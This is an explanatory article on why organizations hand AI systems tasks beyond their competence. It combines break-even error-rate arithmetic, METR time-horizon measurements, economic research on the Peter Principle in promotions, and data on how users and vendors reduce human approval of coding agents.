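# How organizations decide to hand AI systems tasks beyond their competence

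## What counts as a task beyond an AI system's competence

Over-delegation to AI occurs when an organization gives an AI system a task on which the system's extra errors cost more than its use saves. These systems are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write prose and code, and agents, which are language models with tools that let them carry out jobs of many steps, such as fixing a program or settling a refund. Businesses, public bodies and laboratories now use them for work that employees did a few years ago, and a good deal of that use makes sense. Whether a task is beyond a system's competence is hard to judge, because the answer depends on the cost of a mistake as much as on the system.

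### Delegation, consultation and reliance

Delegating a task to an AI system means letting its output or action stand without a person doing or deciding the task. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish this from consultation, in which someone asks for itinerary ideas or a snippet of code, edits or discards the result, and keeps the final decision. The difference depends on what people do with the output. A claims handler who reads each draft letter and rewrites some of them is consulting. If the same handler approves four hundred letters in an afternoon without opening them, the company has delegated the letters, even if it officially calls this "human review".

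*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, uses the word more broadly, to mean a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability together. The narrower meaning is more useful here because organizations often accept outputs before deciding who is accountable for them.

A person over-relies on an AI system by accepting a wrong output, which can happen just once and with a system that is excellent on average, whereas over-delegation is a mistake about a whole class of cases. An accounting firm may be right to delegate expense coding to a system that gets one entry in a hundred wrong, even though some employee will then over-rely on it by accepting a wrong entry. A firm can also over-delegate and see only correct answers for weeks.

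### The break-even error rate

Suppose a person handles a case at a cost of c_h and an AI system handles it at a cost of c_a. The person gets a fraction h of cases wrong, the system gets a fraction e wrong, and each error causes a loss of L. The average cost of a case is then c_h + hL with the person and c_a + eL with the system. Delegation pays while

c_a + eL < c_h + hL

which rearranges to

e < h + (c_h − c_a) / L.

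The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. It is the person's own error rate plus an allowance justified by the savings, and the allowance shrinks as errors get more expensive.

Take a person who costs $6 a case and errs on 2% of cases, and a system that costs $0.60. If an error costs $50 (a wrong refund, say), the limit is 2% + 5.40/50, or 12.8%. If an error costs $5,000, the savings buy almost nothing and the limit is about 2.1%. Now give both tasks to a system that errs 5% of the time:

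| | Error costs $50 | Error costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even error rate | 12.8% | about 2.1% |
| Average cost per case, person | $7.00 | $106.00 |
| Average cost per case, system with 5% errors | $3.10 | $250.60 |

An AI system can be competent at one task and incompetent at another, so its competence has to be judged task by task. Over-delegation means giving a system a task on which its error rate is above the break-even point, with every cost counted.

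Many tasks therefore don't require an AI system to be as reliable as a person. On the $50 task, the system could err six times as often and still be worth using. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the group's standard for an employee. That is good evidence against replacing an Epoch employee with a model. It doesn't by itself show that delegating any one of those tasks would lose money, because that depends on what a substandard result costs and how quickly someone would notice it.

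Several of the task features that Tomašev and colleagues list affect L, the cost of an error. Criticality raises L, and reversibility lowers it. A bad draft of an email takes a minute to fix, while a bad email sent to a customer, a mistaken trade or a deleted database may cost a great deal. Verifiability can lower L sharply. Suppose an automatic test catches every failure at once and a person then does the job for the usual $6. An error now costs about $6 and the break-even rate is 2% + 5.40/6, or 92%, so a system that fails half the time is well worth trying.

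The cost of monitoring belongs in c_a, and including it can reverse the answer. If the $50 task needed $8 of monitoring per case, the system would cost $8.60 before any errors, compared with $7.00 for the person with errors included, so even a perfect system would be more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues make the general point that for high-consequence work, the overhead of rigorous monitoring may make a human more cost-effective.

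The formula also uses the same cost for a system's error as for a person's. The two costs often differ, for instance when one flaw in the system repeats across thousands of cases before anyone spots it. If the system's errors cost $100 each and the person's $50, the limit on the first task falls from 12.8% to 6.4%.

Finally, e is an average over the cases that actually arrive. Imagine a system that errs on 1% of routine cases and 30% of unusual ones. With one unusual case in ten, its error rate is 3.9%; if half the cases are unusual, it is 15.5%, which is too high even for the $50 task. An accuracy figure from a tidy test set describes a different task from the one on the manager's desk. (It may also be possible to split the task and delegate only the routine part.)

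### Two routes to over-delegation

A decider can go wrong on either side of the inequality.

The first route is a false belief about the error rate, e. For example, a manager thinks the system errs on 1% of the $5,000 cases when it actually errs on 5%, and the company loses about $145 per case compared with leaving the work to a person.

On the second route, the manager knows that the system errs on 5% of cases but sets the limit on the error rate too high because L, the loss from each error, leaves out some costs. For example, the manager might count a $50 refund but omit the staff time for repairs, the customers who leave, and the harm to people outside the company. How much of the loss the organization itself bears matters a lot here. If the full loss is $500, the true limit is about 3.1%, not 12.8%. The manager calculates a saving of $3.90 a case, but delegation actually costs $9.60 a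 case more than using the person.

More testing would correct only the first mistake. One decision can contain both, and outsiders can find them hard to tell apart, because a manager who wants the savings has little reason to look hard for errors.

Outcomes are a poor guide to whether anyone made either mistake. A system that makes independent errors on 5% of cases will get its first twenty right about 36% of the time, so a reckless decision can easily look fine for a month, while a careful one can lead to a serious error on the first day. It is fairer to judge the decision by what the decider knew, or could have found out with reasonable effort, when making it. Over-delegation depends on error rates and the consequences of errors, so a decider can over-delegate without being negligent, for example if a sound test happened to contain too few of the cases that later caused trouble.

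It also matters who decides. An executive who sets a headcount target in effect assigns some work to the system, and usually sees the savings more clearly than the errors. A manager chooses which cases the system handles and knows the mix. Workers also delegate, often many times an hour. Biswas and colleagues point out that users of code editors and writing assistants accept or dismiss suggestions with a single action. The vendor chooses the default settings and may have seen the product fail for other customers, but it earns its money from the sale. So the person with the authority to delegate often doesn't have the best estimate of e or L. Agents also delegate subtasks to other agents, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that the delegating agent may assume an ability the recipient lacks.

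### What "completes half the time" means

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, from the evaluation nonprofit METR. METR takes a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. It then runs an agent several times on every task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which, according to the curve, the agent has a 50% chance of success. This length is in human time, and the agent usually finishes much faster.

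METR's November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But a 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and the two tasks in the worked example need success rates of 87.2% and 97.9%.

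In a January note on the limits of the measure, one of its main authors warned that a 50% horizon of X hours does not mean people can delegate tasks under X hours, and that tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating (METR, 2026).

The gap between the two claims can be large. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Extending a logistic curve through those two points to 98% gives a horizon of about one minute, but that number should not be taken literally, because the data do not determine the curve's shape at high success rates. In March, METR (2026) reported that other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. If GPT-5's were twice as long, the same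 arithmetic would give about eight minutes. The January note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

A 50% time horizon describes average success across tasks of a given length, and a model's reliability can vary widely among those tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An organization that could recognize the first third in advance could delegate those tasks with some confidence. Otherwise, it could expect only the average success rate across the tasks.

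METR's tasks may not resemble the work at hand. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR compares its two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer without background knowledge. The horizon can be far shorter in other domains, and one METR follow-up found it 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. Results also vary within a single workplace, so a manager who sees an AI system do only one kind of task can badly misjudge how it would do on another. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI released in November, in which agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (the running of a finished model).

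The writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, the horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are 33 and 41 times shorter than METR-based estimates for comparable models. The METR-based estimates are extrapolated from a general capability index, not measured directly by METR, so the extrapolation may explain some of the difference. The direction of the difference is still hard to dispute, since OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

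### A boundary that moves

Kinniment and colleagues find that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year. Even forecasters who follow this closely underestimate it. In January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. By March, a model released two and a half months after that one had reached about 12 hours (confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the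 horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Progress on messier work is harder to track. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. METR asked models to design evaluations for its own researchers, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. But according to Faisal, the newest systems were "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier was "clearly below" it. Judgments about competence therefore become outdated quickly, and a refusal to delegate may stop being justified within months.

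Much delegation to current systems is justified. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and decide whether to deploy a system. Where errors do little harm, or a test catches them, the break-even rate is high and current models' error rates are often well below it. Keeping such work with people also costs money. In the $50 example, an organization that refuses to delegate to the system with a 5% error rate pays $3.90 more per case.

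## Promotion on past performance among human managers

Organizations were giving people jobs beyond their competence long before AI systems existed, and economists have studied one way this happens in detail. Someone does a job well, the organization promotes them to a different job, and they do that one badly. (Whether any of this applies to software is a separate question.)

In 1969 the psychologist Laurence J. Peter and Raymond Hull named the pattern in *The Peter Principle*, a satirical book about hierarchies. They wrote that "in a hierarchy, every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence". Organizations promote people who do their current job well, and keep promoting them until they reach a job they do badly. They stay in that job because organizations seldom demote anyone. Given enough ranks and time, many posts are held by people who cannot do the work.

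Economists give the Peter Principle a narrower definition that is easier to test. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) defines it as promoting people who excel in their current roles at the expense of those who would make the best managers.

Promoted people might disappoint for at least three reasons. The new job may need different skills. The record that won them the promotion may have been partly luck, which does not last. Or the firm may use promotion as a reward, so that everyone below works harder, and accept a weaker manager as a result. A firm can guard against luck by collecting a longer record or requiring a better one. Neither will reveal skills that the current job doesn't use, so the firm needs other evidence for those. If promotion is a reward, there may be nothing to fix. The firm may know exactly how the person will perform and promote them anyway,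 whereas a firm that overlooks luck or a difference in skills has a false belief about how they will perform.

### Luck in the record

Lazear's paper *The Peter Principle* (2003) shows that promoted people would do worse on average after promotion even if the job never changed. In the model, a worker's measured performance in year 1 is A + ε₁, where A is lasting ability and ε₁ is everything temporary, such as luck, an easy assignment or measurement error. Performance in year 2 is A + ε₂, where ε₂ is independent of ε₁. The firm sees only the total each year, and it promotes everyone whose total in year 1 exceeds a cutoff, A*.

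People can clear the cutoff through ability, luck or both, so those who clear it had good luck on average:

E(ε₁ | A + ε₁ > A*) > 0.

The promoted workers' luck in year 2 averages zero, like everyone else's. Their average performance therefore falls, although nobody's ability has changed. This is called regression to the mean. Anything selected for a high score tends to score lower the next time, because part of the first score was luck. Lazear gives the extreme example of a firm that promotes anyone who tosses three heads in a row. One worker in eight succeeds, and seven out of eight of those winners fail when asked to do it again.

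Performance records reflect both ability and luck. Suppose the two vary equally across workers and both follow a normal distribution. The top 10% by measured performance then average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Half of the variance in scores is luck, so on average half of that lead is luck, and the firm should expect the lead to shrink to about 0.88 standard deviations next time. The expected lead would be 1.58 if luck made up only a tenth of the variance, and 0.35 if it made up four-fifths.

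In this example, the top 10% are still the right people to promote, since the firm should expect the other 90% to score about 0.1 below the mean. A fall in performance after promotion therefore does not prove that the firm chose badly. But a firm that treats 1.75 as a forecast will expect twice the lead it gets, which matters if the new job suits only people above a certain level of ability.

Lazear's remedy is to raise the promotion cutoff. Suppose a worker of ability a produces 1 + 0.5a in an easy job and a in a hard one. Output is the same in both jobs when a = 2, so a firm that could see ability directly would promote everyone above 2. But the firm sees only a score, which is ability plus luck. If ability and luck both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a worker who scores 2 has an expected ability of 1, and would be expected to produce 1.5 in the easy job and 1 in the hard one. Expected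 ability reaches 2 only at a score of about 4, and Lazear calculates a best cutoff of 4.01. If the standard deviation of luck is 0.1 instead of 1, the best cutoff drops to 2.08.

A higher cutoff doesn't prevent the decline, because people who score above 4 also lose about half of their lead. It also excludes most of the people who belong in the harder job. On these assumptions, 2.3% of workers have an ability above 2, but only about 0.2% score above 4.01. Lazear shows that a firm should raise the cutoff when fewer than half of its workers suit the harder job and lower it when more than half do. A firm can also wait longer before deciding. If it averages four years of scores, and luck is independent from year to year, the top group should lose a fifth of its lead instead of half.

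Lazear thinks firms mostly get promotions right, and part of his evidence is that they rarely reverse them. This evidence is weak because demotion is humiliating, and a firm may keep a poor manager simply to avoid it.

The same mathematics covers skills that do not carry over to a new job. Ability can be split into a general part and a part specific to the old job. The job-specific part does not help predict performance in the new job, so a forecast can treat it as luck. If general ability accounts for half of the variance in the old job, job-specific skill for a quarter and luck for a quarter, the top 10% should keep three-quarters of their lead if they stay (about 1.32 standard deviations) but only half if they move (0.88). Many more years in the old job would average out the luck, but a third of the remaining lead would still come from skills that the new job does not use.

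### Sales workers who became managers

Luck alone cannot make the best performers the worst candidates for promotion, because their results drop when their luck fades but stay above their peers'. A difference between the skills needed in the old job and the new one could. Sales is a good place to look for such a difference because firms measure selling in dollars, and managing salespeople is different work that involves coaching, setting quotas and assigning territories.

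Benson and colleagues used records from a company whose software calculates the pay of sales staff. The published version of their study covers 131 US firms from 2005 to 2011 (the working paper covered 214). The 131 firms employed 38,843 sales workers, of whom 1,553 became managers during the period.

To judge the managers, they estimated each one's "manager value added" with a regression of roughly this form:

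log sales = worker effect + manager effect + firm-and-month effect + tenure effect + error.

A manager's value added is estimated by comparing the same workers' sales under different managers, so a manager who inherits a strong team gets credit only for a change in its sales. The estimates are noisy. At face value, they imply that replacing a median manager with one at the 25th percentile would halve a worker's sales, and part of a gap that large must be error.

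The firms promoted people for selling. A worker who sold twice as much as a colleague in the same firm and month was about a third more likely to become a manager the next month. Being the top seller in a team raised the monthly chance of promotion, which averaged 0.23%, by another 0.66 percentage points. But strong sellers made weaker managers. Among managers, having sold twice as much before promotion was associated with 6.1% lower sales per subordinate, which in a typical team of five adds up to almost a third of one person's sales.

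That result is only borderline significant, and it covers only the people firms promoted. Firms rarely promote weak sellers, so the few they do promote may have shown an unusual talent for managing. The average weak seller might be a very poor manager.

Benson and colleagues therefore compared people who only just won promotion. Firms promote many more people in some months than in others, so some workers become managers only because they were candidates in a month with many promotions. To isolate them, the researchers used the firm's promotion rate that month, leaving out the worker and the worker's teammates so that one outstanding candidate could not raise the rate. If a firm cared only about the quality of its managers, the last strong seller it promoted should manage as well as the last weak seller it promoted. Otherwise, the firm could have had better managers by promoting fewer from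 one group and more from the other.

| Sales before promotion | Value added of managers who only just won promotion | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Top third | −0.50 | 0.12 |
| Middle third | −0.02 | 0.25 |
| Bottom third | +0.62 | 0.36 |

The scale is logarithmic and zero is the average manager, so −0.50 means that subordinates sell about 40% less than they would under an average manager. The figure for the bottom third is imprecise, but differences this large would be very unlikely if the three groups managed equally well (p = 0.004). The firms held strong sellers to a lower standard as managers.

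If regression to the mean from individual luck explained this result, strong sellers would fall short of their records but still manage better than weak sellers. In fact, they managed worse. Luck can also affect a whole team. If a firm puts a team's best seller in charge after a lucky year, sales will fall back to normal and the new manager will appear to have caused the fall. To rule this out, Benson and colleagues looked only at the 792 managers who took over teams containing none of their former teammates. Among them, the link between strong selling and weak managing was, if anything, slightly stronger.

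They also checked whether star sellers were valuable as managers in some other way. These managers did not make up the difference with their own sales, and they were no better at recruiting or keeping good staff. Firms still tended to give them larger teams.

The researchers estimated the loss by using sales, shared sales and tenure to predict how well each member of a promoted worker's team would have managed. Always promoting the team member with the highest predicted managerial quality would have raised that quality, measured by subordinates' sales, by about 30%. The teammates the firms did not promote had a predicted managerial quality about 12% higher, on average, than the workers they did, so choosing at random within the team would have produced slightly better managers. These estimates require stronger statistical assumptions than the comparison of marginal promotions does.

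Workers who had shared credit for sales with more colleagues tended to make better managers, and the firms had this information in their records. Yet among workers with equal sales, the firms were more likely to promote those who always sold alone. The evidence that sharing sales predicts good management is weaker, because the link is no longer statistically significant when the comparison covers only marginal promotions. Shared sales may also reflect experience with complicated products rather than skill at teamwork. And if firms promoted people for sharing sales, sellers could start adding each other's names to their deals, which would ruin the measure.

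### Promotion as a reward

Benson and colleagues warn against concluding that the firms made a mistake. Peter and Hull had noticed that promoting a productive worker "serves as a carrot-on-a-stick" for the others. A firm that promoted only the best potential managers would have less bad management, but its workers might put in less effort.

A firm that promotes someone over better sellers might also lose those sellers. Workers who had outsold a newly promoted teammate were 23 percentage points less likely to be with the firm a year later than workers with similar sales who had not outsold one. The passed-over workers' sales also dipped for about three months. A firm could reward good selling with cash instead, but some economists argue that cash bonuses invite more lobbying than promotions do, and a bonus doesn't come with a title.

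Firms also seem to know that they face a trade-off. Those with larger teams, where a bad manager does more damage, gave sales less weight in promotions. Doubling the average team size weakened the link between sales and promotion by almost 30%. Firms that relied more on commissions and bonuses also gave sales less weight. According to Benson and colleagues, a 2013 study by Isabella Grabner and Frank Moers found that a single bank similarly gave current performance less weight in promotions when the next job involved different tasks.

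This is decent evidence that firms adjust in the right direction, but it doesn't show that they adjust enough. None of these studies measured how much harder people work for the chance of promotion, so the 30% is the least that incentive would have to be worth to justify the existing policy. It may be worth that much. But many sales workers already earn large commissions, so promotion should be less necessary as an incentive in sales than in most jobs, and firms there still promote the top sellers. Either a title motivates people in a way that money does not, or some of these firms are wrong to promote their top sellers.

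A firm that deliberately promotes its top sellers, thinking only about how to motivate them, may not count the sales and commissions that subordinates lose under a weak manager.

### Simulated hierarchies

Records from real firms cannot directly show what a different promotion rule would do over decades. A modeler can simulate the effect, but only by assuming how skill in one job relates to skill in the next.

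Pluchino, Rapisarda and Garofalo (2009), in *The Peter Principle Revisited*, simulated an organization with 160 posts on six levels. Each person has an age and a competence score from 1 to 10. People leave at 60, or if their competence is below 4, and someone from the level below fills each vacancy. The researchers made two alternative assumptions about promotion. Under "common sense", people keep their competence when they move up, give or take a point. Under the "Peter hypothesis", the new job gives them a fresh random score that averages about 7, whatever they scored before. Efficiency is everyone's competence added up, with more weight on higher posts. It changed as follows from its starting value:

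| Whom the organization promotes | Competence carries over | Competence does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The best | +9% | −10% |
| The worst | −5% | +12% |
| Someone at random | +2% | +1% |

When competence doesn't carry over between jobs, promoting the best performer moves someone who scores 9 from a job they do well to one where their score is drawn at random and averages 7. Promoting the worst performer instead gives that random draw to someone who was scoring 5. If the best are always promoted, people who draw a low score stay where they are, so incompetence collects in the higher posts, as Peter and Hull described.

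Pluchino and colleagues concluded that an organization that doesn't know which assumption holds should promote at random, or alternate between promoting its best and worst employees. Random promotion gains very little under either assumption, so the main reason to use it is to avoid the risk of the 10% loss.

That loss also depends on the shape of the organization. In *Efficient Promotion Strategies in Hierarchical Organizations*, Pluchino, Rapisarda and Garofalo (2011) let only direct subordinates fill a vacancy. When competence did not carry over from one job to the next, the advantage of random promotion over promoting the best shrank from about 8% to 4% in the smallest network, which had 121 people. The best of three subordinates is usually less exceptional than the best of a whole level, so the organization loses less by moving that person.

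Most promotions fall somewhere between the two assumptions. An engineer who becomes a manager keeps some useful skills and stops using others. Rajguru, Churchill and Graham (2025), in *The Peter Principle Revisited*, modeled this with 100,000 people on five levels. Each person has separate scores from 0 to 1 for technical, management, compliance and soft skills, and performance is an average of the four, weighted by what the job needs. People keep all their skills when they move up, and only the weights change. On a "high-mismatch" ladder, technical skill counts for 90% of performance at the bottom, 50% one level up and nothing from the third level on. On a "transferable-skills" ladder it falls gradually, from 90% to 20% at the top. Average performance across the organization changed as follows over 100 rounds:

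| Promotion rule | High mismatch | Transferable skills |
|---|---|---|
| Best performer | +0.1% | +21.8% |
| Longest-serving | −3.1% | +8.0% |
| Random | −2.4% | +9.0% |
| Best performer, with demotion | +3.8% | +21.1% |
| Best performer, with training | +8.7% | +31.7% |

Here promoting the best performers works better than promoting at random on both ladders. Even on the high-mismatch ladder, the top three levels need similar skills, so a good record at one of them helps predict performance at the next. But on both ladders, about 88% of promotions under this rule put people in jobs they did less well than their old ones. The organization still improved by a fifth on the transferable-skills ladder. This is a second reason, besides luck, not to treat a drop in performance after promotion as proof of a mistake. A better test is whether someone else would have done the new job better.

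When the bottom job depends on only a few skills, promotion on performance can also overlook people who would do well higher up. One simulated worker scored above 0.99 on both management and compliance but only 0.59 on technical skill, so the worker performed modestly in the bottom job. Under a mixed rule that gave length of service a weight of 30%, this worker was promoted after 12 years and reached the top level three rounds later, performing there at 0.97. If promotion had depended on performance alone, the worker would probably have stayed at the bottom.

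These results depend on the modelers' assumptions. The simulations can show that Peter and Hull's argument is coherent and that the best promotion rule depends on how much skill carries over to the new job, but they don't measure how much carries over in a particular firm, so the 10% loss is not an estimate for any real organization. Rajguru and colleagues describe an earlier model in which promoting the best regained its advantage once people could learn quickly enough on the job. The figures in their table come from a single random seed. Nobody in these two models works harder in the hope of promotion or quits after losing out, so the models omit the main benefit that might justify real firms' practice of promoting on past performance.

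The demotion rule removes Peter and Hull's premise that people never move back down. After each round of promotions, anyone whose performance has fallen by at least 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale (Rajguru and colleagues call this 5%) returns to their old job and becomes ineligible for promotion. The best remaining performer from the level below takes the post. On the high-mismatch ladder, the rule raised the organization's final average performance from 0.549 to 0.569 and reduced the average drop per promotion from 0.136 to 0.043.

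On the transferable-skills ladder, demotion reduced the share of promotions with a drop of 0.05 or more from 43.3% to 16.6%, but the organization finished slightly worse off (0.582, against 0.585 without demotion). Rajguru and colleagues attribute this to fewer promotions overall and to some replacements jumping several levels at once. The rule also compares people with their own past performance rather than with whoever would replace them, so it can remove the best person available.

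It also has a loophole. The model tests promoted workers before it fills the vacancies left by demotions, so the replacements escape the test. One replacement with almost no skill in compliance jumped from the bottom to the third level, fell from 0.86 to 0.54 and stayed there for almost the whole simulation.

In the model, a firm can test a promoted worker instantly, exactly and without harm. A real firm would need months to judge a new manager, and any bad decisions in the meantime would hurt the team. Early results would also depend partly on luck, so the firm would demote some good managers and keep some bad ones.

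## How AI systems are given larger tasks on the strength of smaller ones

Seth Herd's *A country of alien idiots in a datacenter* imagines a near future full of useful but often incompetent AI agents. Herd wrote that "a variation of the Peter Principle" guarantees that people will use agents "just beyond their area of reliable competence". The principle might seem to matter less for AI systems than for people, because an organization can test software much more cheaply than it can test a new manager, and can withdraw the software without humiliating anyone. People argued about this in the comments on Herd's essay on the forum LessWrong.

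### Whether the Peter Principle applies to software

One commenter objected that the Peter Principle depends on facts about people that aren't true of language models. A person can only be in one place, so a promotion takes them away from a job they did well. People want promotions, so employers have a reason to give them as rewards. Employers also dislike firing or demoting someone with a good reputation. An organization can keep using a language model for its old tasks while giving it new ones, and doesn't need to reward it. If the model does badly in a trial, the organization can quietly drop it.

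Herd replied that promotion was only a loose analogy for expansion into new kinds of tasks. Once someone makes money from agents in one domain, others will try similar agents in similar but probably somewhat harder domains. Herd also doubted that withdrawal is always painless. Managers who have fired staff in favor of AI would have to rehire and admit a big mistake, and many would rather upgrade the system and work around its problems.

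Copying AI systems removes a limit on how fast mistakes can spread. A firm promotes a salesperson only when it wants another manager, but a company with an AI agent that handles refunds well can put copies of it on complaints, billing and fraud in the same week. Each copy will have the same flaws.

The objector is also right about rewards, and this makes over-delegation harder to excuse. Promoting a top seller may at least motivate the others, but nobody works harder because a chatbot got a bigger job. (The people who championed the chatbot may well get a reward, and so may its vendor.)

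An organization can easily withdraw an AI system during a trial, while the staff who used to do the work are still there. Herd's point is stronger after layoffs, although some companies, including Ford, have taken work back from AI.

There is good evidence that use expands as Herd describes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. The value of the average session, estimated from freelance prices, rose by 27%. Writing and data analysis grew from about 10% of sessions to 20%, and running and configuring software grew from 14% to 21%.

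But success rates in sessions that produced code also rose over those months, and the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. On average, users do not seem to have expanded their tasks faster than the system improved. However, Anthropic used Claude to judge success from the transcripts and could not see whether anyone used the work afterwards. The data also leave out automated runs, in which nobody is present to catch a mistake.

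"Guarantees" is therefore too strong. But an organization that keeps enlarging a system's task until something fails will always go one step too far. The damage depends on how soon someone notices the failure and whether they can still undo that step. New models can also succeed at a job the old ones failed at, whereas Peter and Hull did not expect managers to become competent at jobs that were beyond them.

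Giving an AI system work it can't do reliably is not always over-delegation. Herd thinks an agent that does even half of the work might be worth having, and that can be true when errors do little harm. Herd also expects people to blame agents' mistakes mostly on AI itself, not on the businesses that deploy it. If so, those businesses will underestimate L, the loss from an error, and deploy agents where they shouldn't.

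One of the three explanations for disappointing promotions among people, that promotion is used as a reward, doesn't apply to AI. Luck in the past record matters less for AI, because a company can run software on thousands of test cases and average out most of the luck. The difference in skills between the old task and the new one matters just as much. A long record of well-drafted replies to customers doesn't show whether a system can decide who deserves a refund, so somebody has to guess.

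### From suggestions to teams of agents

An AI system usually gains authority in four steps. At first it suggests and a person acts, then it acts after asking permission, then it acts alone, and finally it directs other agents.

The blog post *The LLM Peter Principle* describes these steps in the code editor Cursor. In Cursor's Composer mode in mid-2024, the user chose the relevant files and gave instructions, and the model made the edits. This worked so well that users began to wonder why they still had to choose the files. Cursor then launched an agent mode that let the model search the code, pick its own files and run commands. At first the model had a lot of trouble with this extra work. Once agents became reliable, vendors encouraged people to stop looking at the code and let agents direct swarms of other agents.

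Composer's good results had depended on the user choosing the files, and the switch to agents gave that task to the model too. The blogger kept going back to Composer while agents were still unreliable, until Cursor disabled it. A customer can't move software back to a smaller task if the vendor has removed the earlier mode, even though doing so may otherwise be easy.

A larger task gives an AI system more chances to go wrong. In Anthropic's session data, each user prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. If each action had an independent 1% chance of ruining the job, a ten-action job would succeed 90% of the time and a hundred-action job only 37%. Agents often notice and fix their own mistakes, so the real decline should be less steep.

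Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how approval habits change with experience. By default, Claude Code then asked permission for every action. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.)

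Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise as they gain experience, moving from approving each action to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to continue, and they may have been more trusting from the start. Interrupting also works only for problems the user can see.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which would mean that under-delegation is the more common mistake. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, which supports that reading. But the rise could also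 be smooth because people grant autonomy out of habit, without much evidence about what each new model can do.

A survey of 203 developers suggests that habit plays a large part in how much autonomy people give AI agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked the developers how much they gave in 11 kinds of work, such as testing, documentation and security. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between kinds of work only 2%. The second figure should be larger if people mainly set autonomy by how well agents do each kind of work, although the remaining 70% may include some judgments of that sort, along with measurement error. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they were no more likely to use safeguards.

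Human involvement also falls as the work gets harder. People had some involvement in 87% of the actions that agents took on the simplest tasks through Anthropic's programming interface, and in 67% of those on highly complex tasks. One reason is that people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, describes the same shift from approving each action to monitoring a stream of them to reading a summary afterwards. When a system can patch a flaw in seconds, human approval becomes a bottleneck, and the paper predicts that organizations will stop requiring it. Most of the actions in Anthropic's data could do little harm, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

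A vendor can also let its AI system do more without approval for all its customers at once. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans. Unless the user has chosen another setting, an automated check now blocks actions that look dangerous and lets the rest proceed without human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change partly on the grounds that human approval had been of little use, since users were approving 97% of permission requests.

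### How a record comes to overstate a system

Organizations usually justify giving an AI system a larger task by pointing to its results on a smaller one. Those results can look better than they should, even when everyone is honest.

Suppose a company tries ten models on 200 cases each, and every model has a true error rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will have a measured error rate of about 2.8% on average, through luck alone. If an error costs $500, the break-even rate for the worker and system in the earlier examples is about 3.1%. The winning model would appear to meet that rate but would lose money at its true rate of 5%. The same regression to the mean occurs among workers in Lazear's model.

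As with promotions, the top scorer is often still the right choice when the candidates differ in ability, but its score overstates its ability. With 2,000 cases per model, the winner would show about 4.3% in this example, much closer to the truth. Running only the winner again on fresh cases takes less testing, and the second result doesn't have this bias.

Pilots can also mislead because a careful manager starts a new system on easy cases, where mistakes do little harm, and so learns little about how it handles difficult ones. The system in the earlier example did far worse on unusual cases than on routine ones, and its error rate was 3.9% when one case in ten was unusual. If only one pilot case in fifty is unusual, the error rate in the pilot will be about 1.6%. If each error costs $500, the system will pass the pilot but fail in regular use.

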